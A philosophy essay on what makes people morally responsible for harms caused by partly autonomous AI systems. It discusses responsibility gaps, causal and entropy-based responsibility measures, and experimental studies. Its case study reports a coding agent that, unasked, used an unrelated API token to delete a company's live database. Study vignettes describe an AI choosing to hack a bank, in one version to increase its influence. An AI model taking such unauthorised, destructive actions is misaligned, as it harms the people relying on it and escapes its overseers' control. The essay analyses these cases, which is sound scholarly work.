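# What makes a person responsible for the harmful action of an AI system

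## The question: who answers for a harm that an AI system chose the steps to

The question of who is morally responsible when an AI system does harm belongs to moral philosophy, with close ties to law and the theory of action. It arises because some of these systems are *partly autonomous*, meaning that people set the goal and the limits but the system chooses some of its own steps. If such a system does harm and cannot itself be responsible, but a person is, then something about that person's relation to the harm must explain why. Philosophers call this the responsibility-grounding relation, or grounding relation for short. The candidates include helping to cause the harm, controlling or supervising the system, intending what it did, acting together with it, using it as an instrument, and holding a role such as owner. Different candidates can imply that different people are responsible for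 the same harm.

### The deletion at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write text and run commands. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the software for testing changes before customers see them, when it ran into a problem with login details. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that gives a program permission to act on another system, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send one request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. Railway's system required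 no confirmation, and in nine seconds it deleted the storage volume that held the live database and its backups.

The next day was a Saturday, and people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Crane's post predates the recovery of the data, so it suggests a larger loss than there turned out to be. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the missing data was back.

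Several parties had a hand in this:

- Crane was the user. Notebookcheck, drawing on what Crane told the magazine Fast Company, reports that he had set the agent to work. He had also created the token, for the purpose of adding and removing web domains.
- PocketOS was the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work, and the rental firms depended on it.
- The company behind Cursor, the coding tool, wrote standing instructions that the agent received along with PocketOS's own rules.
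- Anthropic developed Claude Opus 4.6, the language model inside the tool. The case therefore has two developers.
- Railway issued the token and designed the interface that would wipe a live volume on a single request.

The accounts disagree about whose fault it was. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the way Railway stored backups, and puts off the question of the model's developer. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reports that people online mostly blamed Crane. Writing for Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab admits in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the interface deleted immediately with no way to undo it, and adds that the token carried far more access than the work required. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, says Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could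 do nothing about it. That detail matters for any theory that bases responsibility on supervision, but Crane's own post does not mention it.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it produced a "confession" that listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of what went on inside the system. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and in the conversation, and this conversation called for an apology. The rule that the agent quoted is also narrower than the headlines imply. It forbids destructive *git* commands (git is a program for tracking versions of code). Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the agent went against the rule's obvious purpose but not its wording.

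### Why the agent itself is not a candidate

Functionalism offers one way to take literally the claim that the agent "decided" to delete the volume. It is the view that a state counts as a belief or a goal because of its causal role, regardless of what the system is made of. On a functionalist test that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out, an agent needs representations of how its surroundings are, motivating states that specify how they should be, and the capacity to act when the two do not match. The Go program AlphaGo Zero plausibly passes because it represents the board, aims to win, and picks moves that serve that aim. The PocketOS agent plausibly passes too, since it registered a problem with the credentials, had a task that the problem blocked, and acted to remove the problem.

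Even dogs and small children meet this standard. They are *minimal agents*, which pursue goals on the basis of representations but cannot be responsible for what they do. A *moral agent*, such as a normal adult, also has whatever other capacities responsibility requires.

Most writers on the subject hold that present AI systems are not moral agents. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsibility requires an agent to take its actions as its own commitments. In Keshet's view, a language model cannot do this, because it only samples from a learned probability distribution and its outputs have meaning only through the people who interpret them. A functionalist can answer that the system has a commitment if some state inside it plays every role that a commitment plays in a person.

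Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, supports the majority view with an argument that doesn't depend on that exchange. He argues that to be responsible is to be a fit target for punishment, that punishment must be able to make its target suffer, and that no foreseeable machine can suffer in a way that would move us. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, also makes the capacity to be affected by other people's reactions a necessary condition of responsibility, though it warns against ruling out that future machines could have it. For now we have to look for a responsible person, but if machines one day met all the conditions, we would judge their responsibility much as we judge any adult's.

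### Senses of "responsible"

The handbook chapter separates three uses of the word "responsible" with a story about a laboratory. A scientist is carrying a glass tube of toxin when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She is causally responsible because she is part of how the deaths came about. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be morally responsible, and so a rightful candidate for blame or punishment. She also has role responsibilities, such as checking her tubes for cracks, whether or not anything ever breaks. The dispute about AI concerns moral responsibility. Causal and role responsibility are distinct from it but might be grounds for it.

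Moral responsibility needs to be divided further. A person is *answerable* for a harm when others can rightly call on them to explain, justify or apologise for it. Maximilian Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* illustrates this with a case from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck alone. Kiener holds that the parents may demand an answer from the driver, even if he can truthfully say only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. The driver is not *blameworthy*, because blame requires a fault such as negligence or ill will. *Liability* means owing compensation or being subject to punishment, and strict liability in law applies even to people who can prove that they took every care. Kiener's view that the driver is answerable is not the standard one. David Shoemaker, for instance, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects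 their judgement, so he denies that the driver is answerable for the death.

In the PocketOS case, someone could be responsible in one of these senses but not another. Crane could owe the rental firms an explanation without deserving blame, and his company could owe them money whether or not anyone there was at fault. He had contacted lawyers by the time he wrote his post. Abdelwahab's article explains what happened and announces that Railway now delays every such deletion for 48 hours. That is roughly what it means to answer for one's part in a harm, but the article admits much less than blame would require. So the true answer to "who is responsible?" may depend on whether the question means "who should explain this?" or "who deserves blame?"

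Arguments about blame rely mainly on two conditions. The *control condition* requires that a responsible person had suitable control over the act or its outcome, and much of the debate is over what "suitable" means. The *knowledge condition* requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen, so ignorance is not always an excuse. In the handbook chapter's example, a driver who causes an accident by running a red light is still responsible if she was unaware of the rule, because knowing it is part of a driver's role.

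The dispute over the token shows how hard the knowledge condition can be to apply. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning that a token made for managing domains could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it had he known. He also writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab contradicts this, writing that Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, and even to one environment within it, although the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. So Crane very likely did not know what the token could do, but whether he should have known is open to argument.

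But Crane may have known that a coding agent might run destructive commands without being told to, and his post counts somewhat against him here. It lists earlier incidents of this kind, including one from December 2025 in which Cursor's agent kept executing commands after the user had told it to run nothing. If Crane had heard of these before 24 April, he could foresee the kind of harm, though not this deletion. Whether he meets the condition then depends largely on which of the two it requires him to foresee.

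### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that for a growing class of harms nobody will meet the conditions for responsibility. Andreas Matthias named this problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He starts with ordinary machines, where the maker transfers control to the operator through the manual. The manual specifies what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can predict it, and she accepts responsibility for the results when she switches it on. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual specifies, responsibility returns to the maker. Someone who burns down his house with a working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

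No manual can do this for a machine that rewrites its own rules in use. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that steers using stored images of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how difficult each stretch was. The vehicle falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the decision drew on data the vehicle had gathered on Mars. Matthias gives similar examples of an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. He concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

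Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow gives two reasons not to blame the programmers. They may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. The officer who sent the aircraft might seem responsible in the way officers are for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison if the weapon is merely unpredictable, but rejects it if the weapon really chooses its targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it.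 The machine cannot be punished either, which leaves no one to hold responsible, and Sparrow infers that using such weapons would be unethical.

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if that person had suitable control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
2. A partly autonomous system chose the steps that led to the harm.
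3. Because the system chose them, no person had suitable control over the harm, or no person could have foreseen it.
4. So no person is responsible for the harm.
5. The system is not a moral agent, so it is not responsible either.
6. Someone ought to be responsible for a harm of this kind.
7. So there is a responsibility gap.

In step 3, the system's agency is said to cut the person off from the harm. Sparrow writes that the system's autonomy has "broken" a connection to the programmers. The other steps are definitions, assumptions most parties share, or inferences, with the possible exception of step 6.

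Matthias and Sparrow support step 3 with different arguments, and neither fits PocketOS very well. Matthias relies on machines that change their own rules while running. But the parameters of a model like Claude Opus 4.6 stay fixed while people use it, and the surprise on 24 April came from a general-purpose system meeting a problem that nobody had prepared it for. Testing before release might reduce that kind of unpredictability. Sparrow relies on an agent that acts on goals of its own, whereas the PocketOS agent got its goal from Crane and chose only the means. Sparrow thinks that machines could come to occupy an uneasy space between tools that other people simply use and full moral agents, where he also places child soldiers. It is not obvious that a coding agent has got far into that space, and Sparrow doesn't specify in his paper where it begins.

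Step 1 also leaves unstated when a person must have control. As the handbook chapter points out, Matthias and Sparrow require control over events once they are under way. Crane had almost no such control for nine seconds, though he had plenty beforehand, over whether to use the agent and where to keep the token. Most replies to the argument challenge step 1 or step 3, including the proposal that such a system is just somebody's instrument.

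Step 6 distinguishes a responsibility gap from an accident. When a remotely controlled vehicle is lost in a Martian sandstorm, Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. Sparrow thinks deaths in war are different, because we owe it to our enemies and their relatives that someone can be held responsible for the killing. Lost bookings matter less, though the rental firms would surely still expect someone to answer for them. A gap also differs from not knowing who is responsible. Someone who drops chewing gum on the pavement is responsible for the shoe it ruins, even if nobody finds out who dropped it.

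### Four tests for a grounding relation

To answer this argument it is not enough to name someone. Each proposed relation faces four questions.

1. Does it pick out the right people? A relation that made the rental firms responsible because their fees kept PocketOS in business would reach too far. One that left out everybody at PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway would need a very good argument. Between these extremes people's judgements differ, as the quarrel between Crane and his critics shows, so the test is more use for throwing out bad candidates than for choosing between decent ones.

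2. Does it explain why they are responsible? Something can go along with responsibility without being what makes a person responsible. Railway's chief executive replied to Crane on X, and people who bear some responsibility often do reply, but nobody would say that the reply is what made Railway responsible.

3. Does it allow degrees? In the handbook chapter, a soldier who kills a terror suspect with a working pistol is entirely or largely responsible for the death. Another soldier orders a semi-autonomous drone to fire, relying on faulty information from the drone, and it kills the wrong person. Most people, the chapter suggests, would hold this soldier less responsible, though still responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* puts Matthias's own thesis in graded form: the less people can directly control a technology, the less we can reasonably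 hold them responsible for it. An all-or-nothing relation has trouble with both, and with any case where five parties each did something.

4. Does it survive more autonomy? Imagine a later agent that finds its own tasks, picks the cloud provider and creates the tokens it needs. If Crane was responsible only because he set the task, that ground is gone. Sparrow predicts that those who build and deploy such machines will lose their connection to the harm in this way as the machines become more autonomous. A relation that held firm would be a counterexample to him, while one that gave way could still be the correct account of the systems people use now.

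## Causal contribution: having helped bring the harm about

The simplest proposal is that a person is responsible for a harm because something they did helped to cause it. The usual check is the *but-for test*, which counts an act as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Crane passes because the volume would have survived if he had not set the agent to work on 24 April, or had kept the token somewhere else. Railway passes too, because the 48-hour delay it now applies would have left plenty of time to cancel the deletion. It is less clear whether Anthropic passes, because without Claude Opus 4.6 the tool would presumably have run on another model, which might have done the same thing.

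The rental firms also pass the test if their fees kept PocketOS in business, so the test picks out too many people. We ordinarily single out whatever was unusual or out of order, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition of causation that, for this reason, takes account of what is normal. Customers normally pay fees, whereas an interface that wipes a live volume on one request is abnormal, so the interface looks like a cause and the fees look like background. But "abnormal" here partly means "not how a cloud company ought to build things". If that is why we single out Railway, our judgment depends more on a duty than on causation.

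### Redundant causes and degrees of responsibility

The but-for test also fails to count some people's actions as causes when an outcome has more causes than were needed to produce it. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of an election that Mr B wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, so by the but-for test nobody's vote caused the win. In another example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown, and the test wrongly implies that her throw wasn't a cause.

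Their remedy uses a *structural model*, a set of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. The bottle model has variables for whether each child throws, whether each rock hits, and whether the bottle shatters. Under one equation, Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. To find out what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown, we directly set the variable for her throw to "no", keep the other equations unchanged, and work out the remaining values.

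An act is an *actual cause* of an outcome, roughly, if the outcome would depend on the act once we changed some of the other facts. In the election, if five of the other voters had switched, the tally would have been 6 to 5 and each remaining vote for Mr B would have been decisive. In the bottle case, if Billy hadn't thrown, the shattering would have depended on Suzy's throw. This alone would make Billy's throw a cause too, since the shattering would have depended on it if Suzy hadn't thrown. The definition therefore also requires the dependence to remain when we restore the facts about how the outcome really came about. One of those facts is that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and once we restore it, his throw no longer makes a difference to whether the bottle shatters.

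Chockler and Halpern then turn the number of alterations into a score. The *degree of responsibility* of an act for an outcome is

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the act. An act that is not a cause scores 0. At 11 to 0 each voter needs five changes and scores 1/6, while at 6 to 5 each winning voter needs none and scores 1. This is a measure of causal responsibility, and Chockler and Halpern point out that by design it leaves out intentions and alternative actions, both of which moral responsibility seems to require.

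Suppose a company releases a payment only if two of three approvers agree. The approvers are Ana, Ben and an AI system that checks invoices. One payment goes to a fraudster.

- All three approve. Ana could not have stopped the payment by refusing. If Ben had refused, though, her approval would have been decisive, so N is 1 and she scores 1/2. Ben and the AI system score 1/2 as well.
- Ana and Ben approve and the AI system refuses. Either of them could have stopped the payment alone, so N is 0 and each scores 1. The AI system scores 0.

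The scores are not slices of a cake. They add up to 1.5 in one case and 2 in the other.

In a variant of this case, the AI system simply copies Ana. All three approve again, but if Ana had refused, the system would have refused too and the payment would have failed. She therefore scores 1, while Ben still scores 1/2. If the system decides independently, Ana's score returns to 1/2. On this measure, a system's independence can weaken a person's causal relation to a harm by making her contribution redundant.

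It is doubtful that Ana's moral responsibility shrinks along with her score. She checked the invoice just as carelessly whether or not the AI system also approved it, and a manager could lower everyone's score by adding approvers. (In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter scores only 1/501.) The measure is also of little use where causes form a chain. Crane's decision to use the agent and Railway's decision to delete without delay were both necessary for what happened at PocketOS, so both score 1, however different they seem in other ways. The measure does better at describing how people think about groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, reports that a version of the measure predicted how people shared out responsibility in a group game more accurately than two simpler models did.

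To account for what people knew, Chockler and Halpern define an agent's *degree of blame* as the score she should expect, given what she believes before she acts. Say Ana is certain that Ben will approve and thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI system will. Then her degree of blame for approving is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The calculation can use the beliefs an agent has or the ones she ought to have. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Given what the doctor actually believed, his degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer would argue that he should have read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure, and given what he would then have believed, his degree of blame is high. The dispute over what Crane should have known about the token has the same form.

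### Beckers's definition

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) makes belief part of the definition of responsibility. An agent is responsible for an outcome if the agent had control over the act, the act caused the outcome, and the agent believed that some other act would have avoided responsibility for it. Beckers wants the definition to apply to an AI system's own decisions, so he treats control as present whenever the program runs correctly, which avoids the question of whether such systems are moral agents. The conditions on causation and belief apply equally well to people.

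The condition on belief is circular as it stands, because it mentions responsibility, and there are competing ways to specify it. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees require that the agent failed to minimise the probability of *causing* the outcome. An account that Beckers draws from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner instead requires that the agent failed to minimise the probability that the outcome would *happen*. An agent usually meets both requirements or neither, but not always.

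If Ana is certain that Ben and the AI system will both approve, her approval adds nothing to the probability of the payment, so she is not responsible on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account. If Ben is equally certain about the other two, he isn't responsible either. Beckers discusses a firing squad with the same structure and finds it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible for the death. Braham and van Hees's account avoids this result because Ana could have made sure she was not among the causes by refusing.

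Their own condition gives the wrong result in a stranger case. A bomb has three detonators controlled by two switches. One detonator works if only switch 1 is on, another if only switch 2 is on, and the third whenever switch 1 is on, so the bomb explodes if anyone turns on either switch. An assassin in charge of switch 2 thinks there is a 60% chance that his colleague will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, which raises the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%. The colleague does nothing and the bomb goes off. The assassin is clearly responsible, but he chose the option that was less likely to make him a cause. Turning on switch 2 would make him a cause only if his colleague left switch 1 off, which had a 40% chance. Leaving switch 2 off would have made him a cause if his colleague turned on switch 1, which had a 60% chance, because the detonator that needs switch 1 alone would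 then have worked.

Beckers solves this by ranking the two aims. Agents are responsible if they could have made the outcome less likely and did not. They are also responsible if they could not have made it less likely but could have made themselves less likely to cause it. Under this definition, both Ana and the assassin are responsible.

The three accounts also disagree about causation. Braham and van Hees use the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which defines a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. Ana's and Ben's approvals together suffice for the payment, and Ben's alone would not, so Ana's approval is a cause even when the vote is 3 to 0. Braham and van Hees's version cannot include intermediate steps, so it cannot represent the fact that one assassin's bullet arrived before another's. Once the steps are included, though, if one assassin holds fire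 and the other's bullet kills the victim, holding fire counts as a cause of death, because it was a necessary element of the conditions that let the bullet through. Beckers excludes this result by requiring that the agent could have done something else that would not have led to the outcome by the same route or part of it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a later version of Halpern's structural definition of causation. Beckers objects to that version with a case in which A loads B's gun, B decides not to shoot, and C shoots the prisoner because B did not. Under this definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, although nobody fired that gun. An engineer would be in A's position if they gave one agent a password that it never used, and a second agent then did the damage by other means. The engineer does not seem to have caused that damage.

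Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the amount by which the act raised the probability of the outcome, plus α times the amount by which it raised the probability of the agent causing the outcome. If Ana is certain of Ben and 90% sure of the AI system, her degree of responsibility is 0.1 + α. If she is certain of both, it is α. The definition does not fix the value of α, and in cases of redundancy like this one the degree depends almost entirely on it.

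The more serious limitation for PocketOS is that the probabilities are those of the person being judged. If Crane believed what he says he did about the token, he saw no risk to the database in keeping it in a file, so under Beckers's definition he would not be responsible on account of the token. He might still be responsible under the usual knowledge condition.

### A person's share in a joint decision

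Many AI systems only advise, and a person makes the final decision. How much of that decision is then the person's? Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, developed a measure for this, with autonomous weapons as their main application. It uses entropy, which in information theory is the amount of uncertainty about a variable, counted in bits. If X is the person's choice and Y is the system's recommendation, the person's share is

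Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X).

H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will choose, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the recommendation. The share is 1 if the person's choices are independent of the system and 0 if the recommendation always determines them.

For example, suppose a clerk approves half of all invoices, with advice from a system that recommends approving half. The clerk follows the advice 90% of the time, whichever way it goes. The entropy of the clerk's decisions, H(X), is 1 bit. The entropy that remains once the recommendation is known, H(X|Y), is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the clerk's share is 47%. That is surprisingly high for someone who nearly always follows the advice. If the clerk followed it 99% of the time, the share would drop to 8%.

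Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the measure predicts. In their first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors who had to accept or reject items shown on a screen as rectangles. Defective items tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green square showed how an automatic classifier had judged each item. Half the students got items that were fairly easy to tell apart, and half got items that were hard to tell apart. Each student did 100 trials with a good classifier, which was right about 87% of the time, and 100 with a poor one, which was right about 69% of the time. The analysis used only the last 50 trials with each classifier.

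With the poor classifier, the students behaved much as an ideal decision-maker would. Those with easy rectangles had a share of 85%, compared with an ideal of 87%, and those with hard ones had 77%, compared with an ideal of 69%. With the good classifier, they kept too much of the decision for themselves. Those with easy rectangles had a share of 60%, compared with an ideal of 47%, and those with hard ones had 46%, compared with an ideal of 12%. The students with hard rectangles would have scored higher if they had ignored the rectangles and copied the coloured square. The students did sense that they contributed less with the good classifier, rating their own contribution at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 with the poor one.

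The second experiment gave 30 more students rectangles that were hard to classify and two classifiers that were equally good at telling the items apart. One classifier had the same priorities as the students. The other was set to miss almost no defects, so it also flagged 65% of intact items. The model predicts that a rational person will keep only a 12% share when she uses the classifier with her priorities, but a 73% share when she uses the other. Across the two experiments, Douer and Meyer found that the predictions correlated strongly with what the students did and with how responsible they felt. The one systematic exception was that students who were bad at the task relied too little on a classifier that was much better than they were.

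If this is right, keeping a person in the loop does not ensure that the person contributes anything. When a system is far better than its user, a rational user defers to it, and her share approaches zero. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* applies the measure to a common fault in a dairy factory. The operator's best choice was always to comply with the automation, so the operator's share was zero.

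I would be careful with the word "share" here, though, because the measure counts only what is unique to the person. Someone who ignores the system and tosses a coin gets 100%, while two excellent judges who examine every case separately and always agree get 0% each, although either would have reached the same decisions alone. This is redundancy again, for which Chockler and Halpern's measure would reduce a person's score, but the entropy measure reduces it to zero.

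The measure is also an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, acknowledge that nobody can compute it for a single past event, because one event does not reveal the underlying probabilities. For single events they propose two substitutes. One measures how far the person's own information shaped her estimate of the situation, and the other measures how reasonable her choice was given everything she knew. They set aside cases where the system alone chose and carried out the action, such as automatic emergency braking, and put the human contribution in those cases at zero. By that rule Crane contributed nothing to the deletion, but the rule ignores everything he did before the nine seconds began.

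### Whether the system's own choice breaks the chain

All these measures treat the AI system as one more causal variable. The argument for a responsibility gap requires a stronger claim, that the system's choice breaks the causal link between the harm and the people who acted earlier. The law offers a precedent, since a free and deliberate human act can break the chain of causation. On this view, someone who leaves a ladder in the garden has not caused the burglary a thief commits with it, even though the burglary would not have happened without the ladder. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people treat such acts as special when they judge causes, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports that later experiments confirmed this.

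An AI system's choice may not be enough like the thief's to break the causal chain. A dog that its owner lets loose in a playground chooses whom to bite, and nobody thinks that this choice clears the owner. The same goes for a small child to whom someone hands a loaded gun. The dog and the child are both minimal agents. The natural explanation is that the thief, unlike them, is a moral agent and can take the blame. If that is right, a system that cannot be responsible cannot break the chain. This is a problem for the gap argument, because step 3 depends on the system's agency to break the link between people and the harm, while step 5 is the claim that the system is not a moral agent.

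Sparrow could reply that moral agency is irrelevant, and that what matters is how little the people involved could predict or determine what the system would do. A loose dog would then be a different case, because its owner knows roughly what it might do. This position is reasonable, but it concerns knowledge and control rather than causation. The causal chain from the officer who launches Sparrow's aircraft to the dead soldiers is intact either way.

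The start button argument, from 2025, is a more direct defense of the causal link to a person. However autonomous an AI system appears, it does nothing until a person activates it and gives it a purpose. Its actions depend on a human decision, which is supposed to cast doubt on whether the system is an agent at all.

The claim about dependence is correct, at least for PocketOS, where the agent would have deleted nothing if Crane had not given it a task. But this dependence is weak evidence against the AI's agency. Children owe their existence to their parents, and a soldier may wait for an order before doing anything, yet both are agents. It is also unclear why the last human decision should matter more than earlier ones. Railway's engineers designed their interface before Crane gave the agent its task, and their decision looks at least as relevant to the harm. If an agent runs on a schedule,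 or starts other agents, the last human decision may be one that a former employee made a year ago. The agent still depends on a human decision in that case, as would a far more autonomous system than any we have now. This kind of dependence requires so little that we can infer very little from it about whether the person who made the decision deserves blame.

### How people assign causality

Carro and Lagnado ran five online studies with 689 people in Britain and the United States to find out whom ordinary people regard as the cause. Every participant read a story in which hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank are hacked, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how far it could foresee the result.

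In the first study, 50 participants judged a case in which a user named Henry Brown asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack the bank. They rated the system as much more of a cause than Brown, at 80 against 42, with an effect size of 0.78 (the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps). They also blamed the system more, at 78 against 45.

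The second study, with 159 recruits, varied how much the system decides. In the misuse version, Brown explicitly tells it to break into the accounts, and the ratings reverse, with Brown at 82 and the system at 62 on causality (effect size 0.52), and Brown at 87 and the system at 47 on blame (0.96). In a misalignment version like the first study, the system chooses the means, and its causality rating is again higher than Brown's, at 80 to 51 (0.69). In the last version, the system also chooses the goal, after working out that money would increase its influence, and the ratings hardly change, at 78 for the system and 48 for Brown. Letting the system choose the means therefore changed the ratings substantially, but letting it choose the goal as well made no detectable difference.

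The third study (160 recruits) swapped the roles. An AI system tells Brown to make money quickly, and Brown decides to hack the bank. Participants rated Brown over 90 for causality and the system under 30. An AI system that made the same choice in the original story got 80, so people treat a human's choice as more decisive than a machine's, which fits the idea that human choices break causal chains more completely. When the instruction was to hack the bank, participants rated the human as the greater cause whether he gave the order or carried it out.

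The fourth study (160 recruits) added the developer. In the misuse version, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could find ways to attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the misalignment version, the developer skipped tests that might have revealed the problem, and Brown went grocery shopping while the system worked. The table shows the average ratings alongside those from the second study.

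| Story | User: cause / blame | AI system: cause / blame | Developer: cause / blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, no developer mentioned | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | – |
| Misuse, developer ignored test results | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
| Misalignment, no developer mentioned | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | – |
| Misalignment, developer skipped tests | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |

In the misalignment story, participants rated the developer much higher than the user on both causality (effect size 1.53) and blame (1.55). Mentioning the developer significantly lowered ratings for the user, but not for the system.

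Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results count against the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans causally responsible even when an AI system plays the main role. I don't think the studies can show that. A gap is supposed to arise when nobody is at fault and nobody could have foreseen the harm, but the developer in these studies skipped tests that experts in the story say could have anticipated the failure. A fairer study would include a developer who had done everything right.

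The fifth study reused the stories from the second study with 160 new recruits, but described the AI system as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. In the misalignment story, the user's causality rating fell from 51 to 25, even though the user had done exactly the same thing in both versions. If describing the system in more detail halves causal ratings, they are a poor guide to how much a person contributed.

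Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, studied a more cooperative arrangement. Their 50 participants watched 16 simulated commutes in which a driver called Jane and an AI system share control of a car and fail to reach her workplace on time. The AI system knows which streets are congested, Jane knows which roads are closed, and neither knows about accidents. The system asks whether to switch control, and Jane decides. The commutes formed eight pairs. The same events happened in both commutes of a pair, but the opposite decision would have got them there on time in only one.

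Participants held Jane more responsible than the AI system, and more so when her decision was a bad one given what she knew. They rated her about 6.5 points out of 100 more responsible when the opposite decision would have worked (95% interval from slightly below zero to almost 14), a smaller difference than a but-for theory would lead one to expect. A model that combined whether the opposite decision would have worked with how strongly one would have expected Jane to make it matched the average judgements of her well (correlation 0.83). For the AI system, the best predictor was how long it had been driving (0.96), although judgements of the system varied little between trips. When Tsirtsis and colleagues looked at participants one by one, time spent driving was also the best single predictor of how 21 of the 50 judged Jane. People seem to mean different things by "responsible" in these cases,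 and some seem to mean mainly who was driving.

Jane comes out as more responsible than her AI system, while Brown comes out as less responsible than his when the system chooses to hack the bank. The stories differ in too many ways to be sure why. One difference is that Jane explicitly decides who drives, with relevant knowledge that the system lacks, while Brown makes a vague request and takes no further part.

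### Whether causing the harm is enough, and whether it is necessary

Causing a harm is not enough for blame. Beckers mentions a train that hits a car whose driver has crossed the line illegally, and a hotel guest who turns on a light and sets off a short circuit. Both the train conductor and the guest caused harm, but they could not have known that they would. Answerability may require less. If Kiener is right about the blameless lorry driver, causing a harm could make someone the person to ask for an explanation.

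It is harder to settle whether responsibility requires causation. Billy throws his rock with the same aim and motive as Suzy, and he isn't a cause only because she is faster. We would scold them both. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten in which one rifle holds live bullets, the rest hold blanks and nobody knows which is which. Only one marksman causes the death, yet on their definition each has a degree of blame of 1/10. But perhaps Billy and the marksmen with blanks deserve blame only for what they *tried* or *risked*, and only a cause can deserve blame for the broken bottle or the death itself. That seems right to me, provided that causes include failures to act, such as not stepping in when one could have.

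Other senses of responsibility less clearly require a causal contribution. Beckers accepts that a captain is responsible for what happens on the ship, and a parent for what a child does, even when they didn't cause it. A captain who was asleep when a sailor wrecked the engine may have to explain the damage to the owners and perhaps pay for it. It would be odd to require that the captain had contributed to the damage.

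## Control: being able to determine whether the harm happens

Writers on both sides of the debate about responsibility gaps use the word "control" for several different powers, and a person can have some of them without the others. For example, a driver whose brakes fail without warning can no longer prevent a crash, though she could have prevented it by staying at home. The argument for a responsibility gap depends on whether cases like this count as control, because its first step is that responsibility requires suitable control over the harm, and its third is that nobody has such control once a system chooses its own actions.

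### Four kinds of control

- *Direct operation* means determining each step as it happens, the way a driver steers. Nobody operated the PocketOS agent in this sense, since it chose its own commands.
- *The power to stop* means being able to interrupt a system that is already running. Crane presumably had this power on paper. Whether a supervisor can use it within nine seconds is another matter.
- *The power to decide whether the system runs at all* belonged to Crane as the user and to PocketOS as the deployer.
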